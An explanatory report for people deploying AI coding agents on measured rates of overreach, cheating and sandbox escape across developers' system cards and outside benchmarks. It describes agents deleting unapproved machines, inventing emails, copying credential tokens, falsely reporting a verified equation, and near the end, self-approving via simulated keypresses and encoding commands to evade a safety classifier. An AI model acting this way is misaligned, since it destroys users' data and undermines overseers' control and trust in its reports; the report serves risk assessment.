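| Cheats slightly less on impossible coding tasks | Percentages in a table |
| Takes fewer reckless destructive actions when coding | Average scores in a chart |
| Takes planted shortcuts slightly less often in computer use | Words only |
| Finds more workarounds of its own in computer use | Percentages in a chart |
| Unlike earlier models, keeps doing so when told not to | Percentages in a chart |

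The claim about destructive actions comes from more than 100 realistic coding scenarios in which the model could, for instance, overwrite a colleague's work or wipe stored data. Opus 4.5 graded each session from 1 to 10. An average grade doesn't show how often data would have been lost, because one disastrous session among many careful ones barely changes it.

For the computer-use test, Anthropic altered the software so that the intended solution to each task no longer worked, and the right response was to go back to the user. It also planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page. It then recorded whether the model took the shortcut and whether it found some other workaround without asking.

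When a task could not be done as given, Opus 4.6 often devised a workaround. Asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes invented the email and sent it. Asked to label an issue in a nonexistent code repository, it created both the repository and the issue. Anthropic also ran the test with system prompts that discouraged such behaviour, but Opus 4.6 continued to do it.

Sonnet 4.6, whose card followed on February 17, was worse by default but responded better to a cautious system prompt. Anthropic concluded that it could "easily mitigate" the behaviour with such a prompt. The card again gives the percentages in a chart.

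Anthropic ran an updated version of the test in April. According to *Section 4a*'s reading of the new chart, the rates with a prompt that discouraged workarounds were 31.6% for Opus 4.6, 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The updated test may have been harder, but "easily" was too strong if Sonnet 4.6 still used workarounds in about one in five impossible tasks.

These rates apply only to tasks that the agent cannot complete as asked. To apply them, a deployer would need to know how often their own agents face such tasks. The rates also give equal weight to an invented email to a customer and an unnecessary repository.

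By Anthropic's measures, Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor in coding but less careful in computer use. A deployer who runs agents in both settings needs both results, because a single overreach rate would have hidden the difference.

In February, Anthropic had other data from which it could have calculated a rate. A monitor based on Opus 4.5 checked about 10% of the actions Opus 4.6 took in Claude Code during internal use, and Anthropic later did the same for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic therefore knew roughly how many actions the monitor had checked and how many it had flagged, but the two system cards give neither number and describe the incidents it found as occasional.

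### A simulated production emergency

The Mythos Preview card came out on April 7. Earlier versions of the model had sometimes taken reckless steps to finish a task during internal use, and Anthropic says it did not know how serious the risk was when it let staff use them. Anthropic's regular automated audit cannot easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which these incidents happened, so the company built two tests for destructive actions, described in section 4.3.1 of the card.

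In the destructive production evaluation, the model takes over partway through a task that is difficult to finish without side effects. It is under time pressure and cannot ask anyone for guidance. An unauthorised destructive action is a tempting way to solve the problem. Another model simulates the results of its commands, so no real system is at risk.

The model can fail by doing something destructive or by being "ineffective", which means giving up before it has looked properly for a safe solution. Like OpenAI's combined score, counting ineffective runs prevents a model from doing well by refusing to act.

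Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time, for a total failure rate of 0.8%. Anthropic's text gives no other rates for this test. The other models' results appear in a chart, which *Section 4a* reads as showing total failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6.

These totals, including the 25.0% and 8.2%, combine destructive actions with cases of giving up too early, so they are not rates of destruction. *Section 4a* in one place mistakenly reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.8% of the time, but most of those failures were cases of giving up too early. The chart splits each bar by type, but Anthropic describes the split in words only for Mythos Preview. Total failures fell about tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but destructive actions alone could have fallen by more or less than that.

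Anthropic doesn't state the number of runs either. At least 364 runs are needed to produce both 0.3% and 0.5% after rounding, with one destructive run and two ineffective ones. If the test was that small, the true destructive rate could be as high as about 1.5%, but the gap between 8.2% and 0.8% would still be far too large to be due to chance.

A more serious doubt is whether the improvement would carry over to real systems. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times to address reckless behaviour, which could have helped it on a test of the same behaviour. However, Anthropic says its tests don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training.

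The model might also have recognised the simulation. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal workings suggested that it considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of sessions in the main audit, which similarly used invented tool results. The 0.3% figure is therefore best read as a rate for simulated emergencies rather than real ones.

### When the 8.2% appeared

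The Opus 4.6 system card did not include the 8.2% figure. Anthropic describes the evaluation as new for Mythos Preview, so deployers who adopted Opus 4.6 in February had no such figure until April 7. Deployers who adopted the older Opus 4.5 waited longer for its 25.0% figure.

Even in April, many people running Opus 4.6 could easily have missed the figure. It was in a chart on page 87 of the card for Mythos Preview, a model that most customers could not use, and they had little reason to look there for news about their own agent. Anthropic lists corrections at the front of the Mythos Preview card, and a similar dated note in the Opus 4.6 card would have reached the people concerned.

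The delay mattered less for deployers who used the February card to choose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They could already read there that the newer model was more careful with destructive actions in coding, which the later test supported. But they could not tell how large the difference was, or how often Opus 4.6 still failed under pressure.

### Returning to the moment before the damage

Anthropic's other April test uses real sessions. The procedure was as follows:

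1. Anthropic searched its internal Claude Code sessions for cases in which Opus 4.6 or some version of Mythos Preview had acted destructively without explicit permission. Examples include deleting files, stopping running jobs and forcing changes through Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code.
2. It cut each session off just before the destructive act.
3. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each produced one new action from that point.
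4. Another model judged whether the new action was destructive, and whether the case was clear or borderline.

The results are in a chart with 95% intervals, and the text gives no percentages. *Section 4a* and *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page from the same wiki, both give estimates from the chart of roughly 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, *Section 4a* gives about 15% and *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives 18% to 25%. Because these estimates differ, a deployer can rely on Mythos Preview having the lower rate, but not on the exact size of the difference.

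Anthropic chose only sessions that contained a destructive act for this test, so the 40% rate for Opus 4.6 doesn't mean that the model destroys something in 40% of all sessions.

Suppose an agent makes a million decisions. At each of 100 of them, it has a 45% chance of destroying something, and at the rest it has none. It will do damage about 45 times, or in 0.0045% of its decisions. If its developer finds those 45 cases, rewinds each one and lets the agent decide again, the agent will do damage in about 45% of the reruns. With 10,000 dangerous decisions instead of 100, the agent would do damage a hundred times as often, but the rate in the reruns would still be about 45%.

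Let *p* be the chance of a destructive act at a given decision. The ordinary frequency is the average of *p* over all decisions. Resampling an agent's own failures instead gives the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*, because riskier decisions are more likely to be among those failures. The ordinary frequency depends heavily on how common dangerous moments are, while the resampled rate mostly reflects how badly the agent handles them.

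OpenAI's deployment simulation also resamples recorded sessions, but OpenAI did not pick those sessions for their misbehaviour. Its rate of 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore serve as a rough frequency per turn in OpenAI's internal use. Anthropic's 40% for Opus 4.6 is about 300 times as high, but because the sessions were selected differently, the gap does not show that Opus 4.6 is more dangerous.

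### Whose mistakes the models inherit

Even the comparison between Anthropic's two models needs care, because the collection is made up of situations that Opus 4.6 handled badly. Another model could handle just as many other situations badly and still look better on this collection. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in a footnote on a related method.

The Opus 4.6 card, published in February, includes a resampling test on chat conversations that had gone wrong with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reported no results for those two models because they would have been biased.

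For the Claude Code test, Anthropic used failures from both models being compared. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, which is good evidence that it really was more careful. But the size of its lead depended heavily on which model's sessions the test used.

The comparison could still have favored Mythos Preview somewhat on both sets. Its sessions came from several versions of the model, and Anthropic changed the training between versions. The final version was therefore tested partly on mistakes made by earlier versions, after training meant to correct them, while Opus 4.6 was tested on its own mistakes.

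When Opus 4.6 started from a point where a model had previously done damage, it chose a destructive action less than half the time. Much therefore depends on chance, and the same job could go well one day and badly the next with the same prompt and files. For deployers, this means one clean trial run is weak evidence that a job is safe to leave overnight.

Anthropic also ran a replay that was closer to OpenAI's. Before it let staff use Mythos Preview in tools such as Claude Code, it spent 24 hours on safety checks, one of which replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents. With no selection for damage, such a replay could have been used to estimate how often overreach occurs in ordinary use, but Anthropic's account of the exercise includes no rate.

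The exercise also missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only in later internal use. Anthropic attributes this partly to the behaviour being rare and likely to show up only over a large number of sessions. That is a good reason to distrust a low rate from a small replay, but readers could have judged this for themselves if Anthropic had published the rate with its sample size.

### Upper limits from internal monitoring

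Anthropic's closest approach to a frequency comes from automated monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos Preview. The monitoring mostly caught earlier versions of the model:

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user likely intended | Under 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% |
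| Putting confidential data where outsiders could reach it | Under 0.0002% |

A completion is a single response from the model, such as one tool call, and a long session can contain hundreds.

None of these categories covers deleted or overwritten data, which is probably what most deployers fear. For serious incidents overall, Anthropic says only that it saw "a few dozen" in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It doesn't say how many sessions or weeks of work produced them, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

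Upper limits are also a poor way to compare models, because true rates could differ tenfold and still fall under the same limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, again gives a limit of 0.01% for attempts to get past a network filter. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same limit for unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task.

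Anthropic evidently has more precise figures than it published, because it makes finer comparisons in words. It says Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than Mythos Preview, except for restrictions on network requests, where the two were similar. A deployer considering Opus 4.8 would have learned more from two approximate rates than from the shared limit.

### A return to description

The Opus 4.8 card has no section on the destructive production evaluation, so a deployer who had found the 8.2% figure for Opus 4.6 in April could not look up the matching figure for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was now offering as an upgrade. But the card states that reckless and destructive actions were "significantly reduced" compared with the two previous Opus models.

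In Anthropic's automated audit, one model invents a scenario, plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model being tested, and another scores the result. Anthropic ran about 2,600 of these investigations on each model, more than the published sample for any of its dedicated overreach tests. One score, "reckless tool-use", covers actions that go beyond the request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse.

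This matches overreach well, but the result is an average score rather than a rate. In the similar audit for the Mythos Preview card, *Section 4a* puts the averages at about 1.26 for Opus 4.6 and 1.09 for Mythos Preview, on a scale that starts at 1. An average of 1.26 could mean that 26% of investigations scored a harmless 2, or that about 3% scored the worst possible 10, with the rest scoring 1. That difference matters a great deal to someone guarding a database. Anthropic could show which case applies by reporting the share of investigations above a fixed score.

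Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.8 could tell tests from real work. The model easily recognised fully simulated sessions as less realistic than 89 real ones, but it had more trouble telling apart real sessions and those run in a working Claude Code sandbox that began with real recordings. This suggests that tests with real tools and files give more trustworthy rates than tests like the destructive production evaluation, in which another model simulates every result.

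The summaries of the next few cards describe overreach in general terms. Anthropic (2026) had published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by June 11, when it posted corrections. The two are forms of the same model: Fable 5 is for general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as hacking and biology, and Mythos 5 is for approved partners. Anthropic warns in the summary that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, but gives no rate there.

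Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 30, 2026) rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026), Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties.

Anthropic uses "alignment risk" to mean the chance that a misaligned model will contribute to very serious harm, such as a large-scale catastrophe. A model could deserve a rating of "very low" and still delete a customer's files once a week, so a deployer could easily misread these ratings.

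### Escaping a weakened sandbox

Figures for a specific kind of overreach returned in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The test used a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, so that credentials and files outside it were within the model's reach. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026):

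| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

The denominator is the number of test scenarios, each of which offered the model a way out. In a sandbox without known gaps, the rate should be close to zero for any of these models unless it finds a flaw of its own. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

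Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied. Telling 3.1% from 3.3% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 60,000 scenarios per model, far more than a test like this is likely to contain. But chance is very unlikely to explain the drop from 39%, even if the test had only 50 scenarios.

Some of the drop may still come from the model recognising that it is being tested. Help Net Security also reported that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

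The 39% should also interest users of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Fable 5's extra safeguards detect dangerous subjects, and they would not necessarily stop an agent from picking up a password while repairing a web shop. In June, Anthropic had summed up Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. A deployer who read only that summary would have had no reason to expect the model to leave a faulty sandbox in two out of five scenarios, or to check that their own sandbox had no passwords within reach.

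## What do other developers and outside testers report?

Google has published some comparisons of how often its models overreach, and outside testers have measured models from xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The outside figures are mostly absolute rates, which makes them more useful than Google's relative ones. But they come from tests rather than ordinary work, so they can't replace an estimate like the one OpenAI made from replayed sessions.

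### Google's relative figures

In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports a 26% reduction in actions beyond the task's scope and a fall of almost 80% in alerts about serious misbehaviour during coding work with Google's teams. The article gives no starting rate for either change. An 80% fall could mean going from one serious alert in 100 sessions to one in 500, which would be a strong reason to switch models, or from one in 100,000 to one in 500,000, which most teams would never notice.

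Google also reports a 29% reduction in "under-service", which presumably means doing less than the user asked. This makes the 26% figure more meaningful, because Carbon apparently didn't achieve it by attempting less.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed no card for Carbon in late November. Google was offering the model only to selected cyber defenders at first, so few deployers had to choose without a card. Gemini 4 Argon, which is widely available, has a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report. thezvi explains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that overreach is down, but the word there means pushing ahead with tasks that can't be done. An agent that spends an hour on an impossible repair overreaches in that sense even if it touches nothing outside the job. This kind of overreach overlaps with acting outside the job only when the agent improvises a way around the obstacle, as Opus 4.6 did in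 Anthropic's computer-use tests.

Google probably has the data to estimate how often overreach happens. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a monitoring system that has analysed a million coding agent tasks, about 18 times as many as OpenAI replayed for GPT-6 Astra. The agent had often misread the request or been too eager to achieve the user's goal, and most flagged events did not come from hostile intent. Shah and Flynn don't give the number of flagged events. Damage that occurs once in 100,000 tasks should turn up about ten times in a million, so Google could measure rare events that a replay of 50,000 sessions would probably miss. Readers would also need the monitor's recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches, because if it catches only half of all deletions, the published rate will be half the true one. Google says it measures recall.

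Google has left out absolute numbers since at least 2025. The AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, notes that Google reported none for its usage-policy tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Index also found no description of sandboxing for Gemini, but Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* now explains that Gemini browses and runs code in isolated virtual machines by default, and that a separate agent should require confirmation before high-impact actions.

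xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) has a section on agents, but it covers "agentic abuse", meaning people who use the agent to do harm. A model could refuse every malicious request and still wipe a customer's database during a cleanup. xAI has since released Grok 4.7, and an outside tester has measured how often it cheats.

### Scaffolds from Cursor, GitHub and others

Deployers who use a model through Cursor or GitHub's Copilot also depend on that product's safeguards. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default protections in six scaffolds:

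| Scaffold | Editing project files | Files outside the project | Default filter on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 rules | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks to read, blocks writing | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | 75 rules | Optional |
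| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Blocks | 122 rules | Optional |

The two middle columns on files apply only to the scaffold's own editing tools. An agent can often get around those restrictions with a shell command, and this loophole contributed to 77 of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. "With fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the scaffold offers to rerun it outside. A long list of filter rules also protects less than it seems to, because the filter checks a command's text rather than its effect. For example, an agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python.

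The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and include 97 about Claude Code, 61 about Codex, 37 about Cursor and 28 about Copilot. These counts can't be used to rank the products, because the number of sessions behind them is unknown, and a popular product can attract more reports even if it is safer. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub issues, which also over-represents products whose users complain there.

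The reports are more informative about severity. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss and 31% were easy to recover from. People are probably more likely to report permanent losses, so the true share may be lower. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a deployer can't count on the agent to report the problem.

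Zhong and colleagues found that scaffold failures contributed to 218 of the reports and model failures to 168, with some reports involving both. So even a system card with perfect figures for the model would leave out much of what went wrong.

### Cheating on tests

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, or cheating on tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar benchmark called CheatBench. The table shows Gray Swan's rates, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and CheatBench's rates, as reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A dash means the article gives no figure.

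| Developer | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) | 11% (Opus 5.5) |
| Meta | – | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) |
| DeepSeek | – | 75% |

Cheating and overreach only partly overlap. Suppose an agent has to fix a web shop's failing checkout tests. If it rewrites the tests so they always pass, it has cheated, and it has also overreached if the user wanted the tests left alone. If it writes checkout code that returns only the answers the tests expect, it has cheated without touching anything off limits. If it empties the live database in an honest attempt to fix the problem, it has overreached without cheating. A low cheating rate is therefore mildly encouraging at most for a deployer who fears data loss.

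Gray Swan's rates cover 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Repeated runs don't add new kinds of scenarios. A rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the others. In the second case, cheating would be a serious problem, but only for deployers whose work resembles that scenario.

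Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok or Gemini on both benchmarks, but its rate on CheatBench is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. The results may differ more for OpenAI's models, which took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. On CheatBench, Muse Spark had the second-lowest rate, 39%, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least that often. The benchmarks may have covered different model versions.

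Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI developers. It says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. It lets others reuse the results, so outsiders can check them.

### METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The cheating rate it detected was higher than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids, so its rate measures overreach more closely than a count of faked results would.

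METR gives no percentage for Sol's cheating, but its time-horizon estimates show how much the cheating mattered. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimated Sol's at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Sol must therefore have cheated on many of the tasks that most affect the estimate, but a deployer can't convert that into a rate for ordinary coding.

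METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR could publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential material, such as the internal incidents it had shared. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried to soften them. METR mentions that the internal incidents included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour, but readers can't tell how common the incidents were.

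The UK AI Security Institute has published counts from 122 test runs with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the intended scope, spread over 10 runs, Scientific American reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Some of the 19 actions reached real people outside the test. The count of runs is safer to use than the count of actions, because a single bad decision can lead to several actions. Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but that average is a poor estimate of any one model's rate, because Mythos 5 accounts for nearly all the cases.

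All of these counts depend on what the testers can detect. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its cheating figures reflect what its review tool detected and are not an absolute measure of how a model behaves. People checked each detection, but the tool could have missed cases, so the true number may be higher.

### Vague instructions

Academic researchers have measured overreach more directly, though little such work existed until recently. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists one paper on the subject, *Overeager Coding Agents* by Qu and colleagues. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 5.4% of runs in Codex CLI and 10.4% in Gemini CLI, with OpenHands and Claude Code at the two extremes. The researchers had disabled permission checks. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those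 flagged by the automatic scoring were false alarms, all in one type of scenario, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how coding agents handle unclear requests. Its benchmark has 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each task comes in 32 wordings that vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they name the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The agents worked in isolated containers and never had to ask for approval. Fixed rules compared the system before and after each run to detect changes that affected the wrong object or went too far.

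| Scaffold and model | Correct and within scope | Overstepped (all runs) | Overstepped (runs in which it acted) | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

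The paper's abstract reports that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek V4 shows why a deployer should look at both. Once it acted, it overstepped about as often as most of the others, but it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question, so it overstepped most overall. It also completed the most tasks correctly, so a deployer who looked only at completed work would choose it.

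How precisely the user identified the target mattered most. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs where the user named the exact target, but in only 8.6% where the reference was vaguest. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

Only a quarter of the prompts named the target exactly, and real requests may be clearer. Ji and colleagues caution that their rates don't predict incidents in workplaces where people approve actions. The small models they tested are also much less capable than the best ones now available.

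Changing the scaffold barely affected the overall rate in Ji and colleagues' study. Haiku 4.5 overstepped in 27.0% of runs in Claude Code and 27.9% in OpenCode, whereas Qu and colleagues saw differences of more than 20 points between scaffolds with Sonnet 4.6. Ji and colleagues may have found less variation because they didn't include a scaffold as cautious as OpenHands. Their scaffolds did affect what the agent did when it held back. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run.

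### Unrequested deletions

For a deployer worried about lost files, the closest match is a benchmark by Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. It counts a run as a failure if the agent removes at least one original file that it had no request to remove. The coding tasks ask the agent to write a missing function. The file tasks ask it to delete a file, find and remove one that doesn't belong, or move a function from one file to another. These are the shares of runs with an unrequested deletion:

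| Scaffold and model | Coding tasks | File tasks |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| smolagents, Qwen-Coder-30B | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen-Coder-30B | 0.0% | 8.5% |

An agent that almost never deletes anything while writing code can delete something in one of every six file tasks, so a single average over both kinds of task would be misleading. Model rankings also depend on the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate in smolagents, a small open-source scaffold, and the highest in OpenHands.

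Some of these deletions are probably mistakes, because an agent that has to work out which file doesn't belong may pick the wrong one. Clearer limits in the prompt wouldn't prevent that. Do and colleagues reached a similar view about misbehaviour in general, and gave the agents purpose-built tools and written guidelines. This cut the average rate across all the types of misbehaviour they measured by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands.

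### Damage hidden inside a command

An agent can also do damage through a command that looks harmless, such as a build script that overwrites a settings file. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the agent thought the change was part of the job, but the user could still reject it.

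These 11 tasks can't show how often side effects occur, because the researchers planted one in each. With so few tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 94%. Every change stayed reversible, even those the agent failed to question, which is a stronger result. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often. This is good evidence for deployers that holding changes for review need not make an agent less useful.

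### Where outside tests help a deployer most

Outside tests are usually the better guide for choosing between models from different companies, because the tester gives every model the same tasks and has less reason than a developer to favour one. Academic testers also try combinations that a developer has little reason to try, such as its own model in a rival's scaffold. They usually state whether the agent needed approval, which OpenAI does not do for its estimates from replayed sessions.

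Outside testers are less helpful for new models. Do and colleagues published results in October 2026 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models that were by then more than a year old. Gray Swan published a rate for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after OpenAI published the model's system card, but it measured cheating rather than overreach. A deployer who has to decide on a model in the week of its release will usually have only the developer's figures.

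Outside testers also can't measure how often overreach happens in ordinary use, because the developers hold the session logs. The studies by Qu and Ji don't show how much an approval step would help, because both ran without one.

Qu and colleagues plan to release their benchmark with its recording tools, and say that adding a new agent takes about 100 lines of Python. A team could then test its own scaffold, prompt and permission mode before giving an agent access to live systems. The scenarios would still be artificial, but the team would no longer have to guess how far its setup differs from the one in a system card.

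## What do example transcripts tell a deployer that a rate does not?

A rate shows a deployer how often a failure happens but not why. On Transformer's reading, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved seriously in about one replayed turn in 400, and that figure would be the same whether it had been wiping servers or using someone else's passwords. Deployers depend on the incidents that developers describe in their system cards to learn about causes. These accounts give deployers good ideas for controls, but very few come with the information needed to judge how common the failure is.

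### Three incidents at OpenAI

The GPT-5.6 card contains short summaries of three incidents from OpenAI's internal use of Sol. The automated monitor that grades coding sessions wrote the summaries, so readers don't see the user's exact request or the agent's commands.

In one session, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. When the agent did not find them in the one namespace it searched, it picked three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and force-removed worktrees (working copies of a code project). It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that one machine may have lost uncommitted work.

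In another session, the agent edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the monitor, the agent knew this was false. When challenged, the agent found that the script assigned the expected answer, which the integral had never produced.

In the remaining incident, a remote object-tracking job could not read its files in the cloud. The user had asked the agent to keep the pipeline running. The agent searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the job's host, and relaunched the job.

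These incidents call for different precautions. A backup might have saved the work on the virtual machine, but somebody has to find and revoke the copied tokens. In the equation case, the agent recorded a check that never happened. This is a false report rather than damage to something off limits, but it matters to anyone who relies on an agent's account of its own work.

### From a missing name to a control

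The virtual-machine summary has enough detail for a deployer to work back from the damage to a precaution, and it is the closest of the three to the file deletions that GPT-5.6's users later reported. The sequence was:

1. **Trigger:** the agent could not find the targets the user had named.
2. **Faulty step:** it substituted other targets without asking.
3. **Damage:** it ran destructive commands on them.

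Ji and colleagues found that agents did far better when the user named the exact target, but this user had named it and the agent still went wrong. A missing target was also the trigger in Anthropic's computer-use tests, where Opus 4.6 sometimes invented an email it could not find and sent it. Missing targets therefore look like a general weak point rather than a quirk of one session.

A deployer could use the system prompt to tell the agent to stop when a target does not match. Anthropic tested a similar prompt on more than 100 coding tasks, telling the model to stop and ask if anything was unclear and to get approval before running anything irreversible. With this prompt, Mythos Preview almost always avoided irreversible operations. Other models may follow such prompts less reliably. Opus 4.6 still used workarounds in nearly a third of impossible computer tasks when the prompt discouraged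 workarounds.

A check outside the model would be more dependable. The deployer could run cleanup commands through a small script that holds a list of the machines the user approved and rejects commands aimed at any other. If the list contained machines 1, 2 and 3, the script would block a command aimed at machine 5, whatever the agent had concluded about it. The script would have to cover killing programs and removing worktrees as well as deleting machines, because the summary mentions all three. A deployer who had just a rate for "destructive actions" could easily have guarded only the delete command.

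An approval prompt might have worked less well, because the user would have had to notice three wrong names in a command. OpenAI replaced the real names with numbers, so readers can't tell how similar the names were or how hard the mistake would have been to spot.

Deployers can test whichever control they choose on disposable machines, by asking the agent to delete a machine that does not exist while others with similar names do. They should repeat the test many times, because even 30 runs without a substitution would be compatible with a true substitution rate of nearly 10%.

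### Blocked agents at Anthropic

The Mythos Preview card describes several of the few dozen incidents that Anthropic considered significant. In one, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations run by all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

The warnings evidently weren't enough, but permissions that let each researcher's agent stop only that researcher's jobs would have helped. A rule about missing targets would not have helped here, because the target existed and the agent's action affected more than it should have.

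Another incident shows a weakness in approval prompts. After being blocked from starting a second agent with permission checks off, an early version of the model started one with the default permissions. It then wrote a script that simulated the keypress for "approve" whenever the new agent reached a prompt. The second agent was running in a mode that asks a person for approval, but the script was giving it. This suggests keeping agents from typing into the terminal where approvals appear, a precaution that a deployer would be unlikely to work out from a rate.

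Anthropic also generalises from many such cases, which is more useful than any single example. Attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the agent lacked the access its task required or when an outage or bug blocked it. For instance, during outages of the classifier that reviews commands, the model sometimes encoded its commands to try to get them past the classifier, without success.

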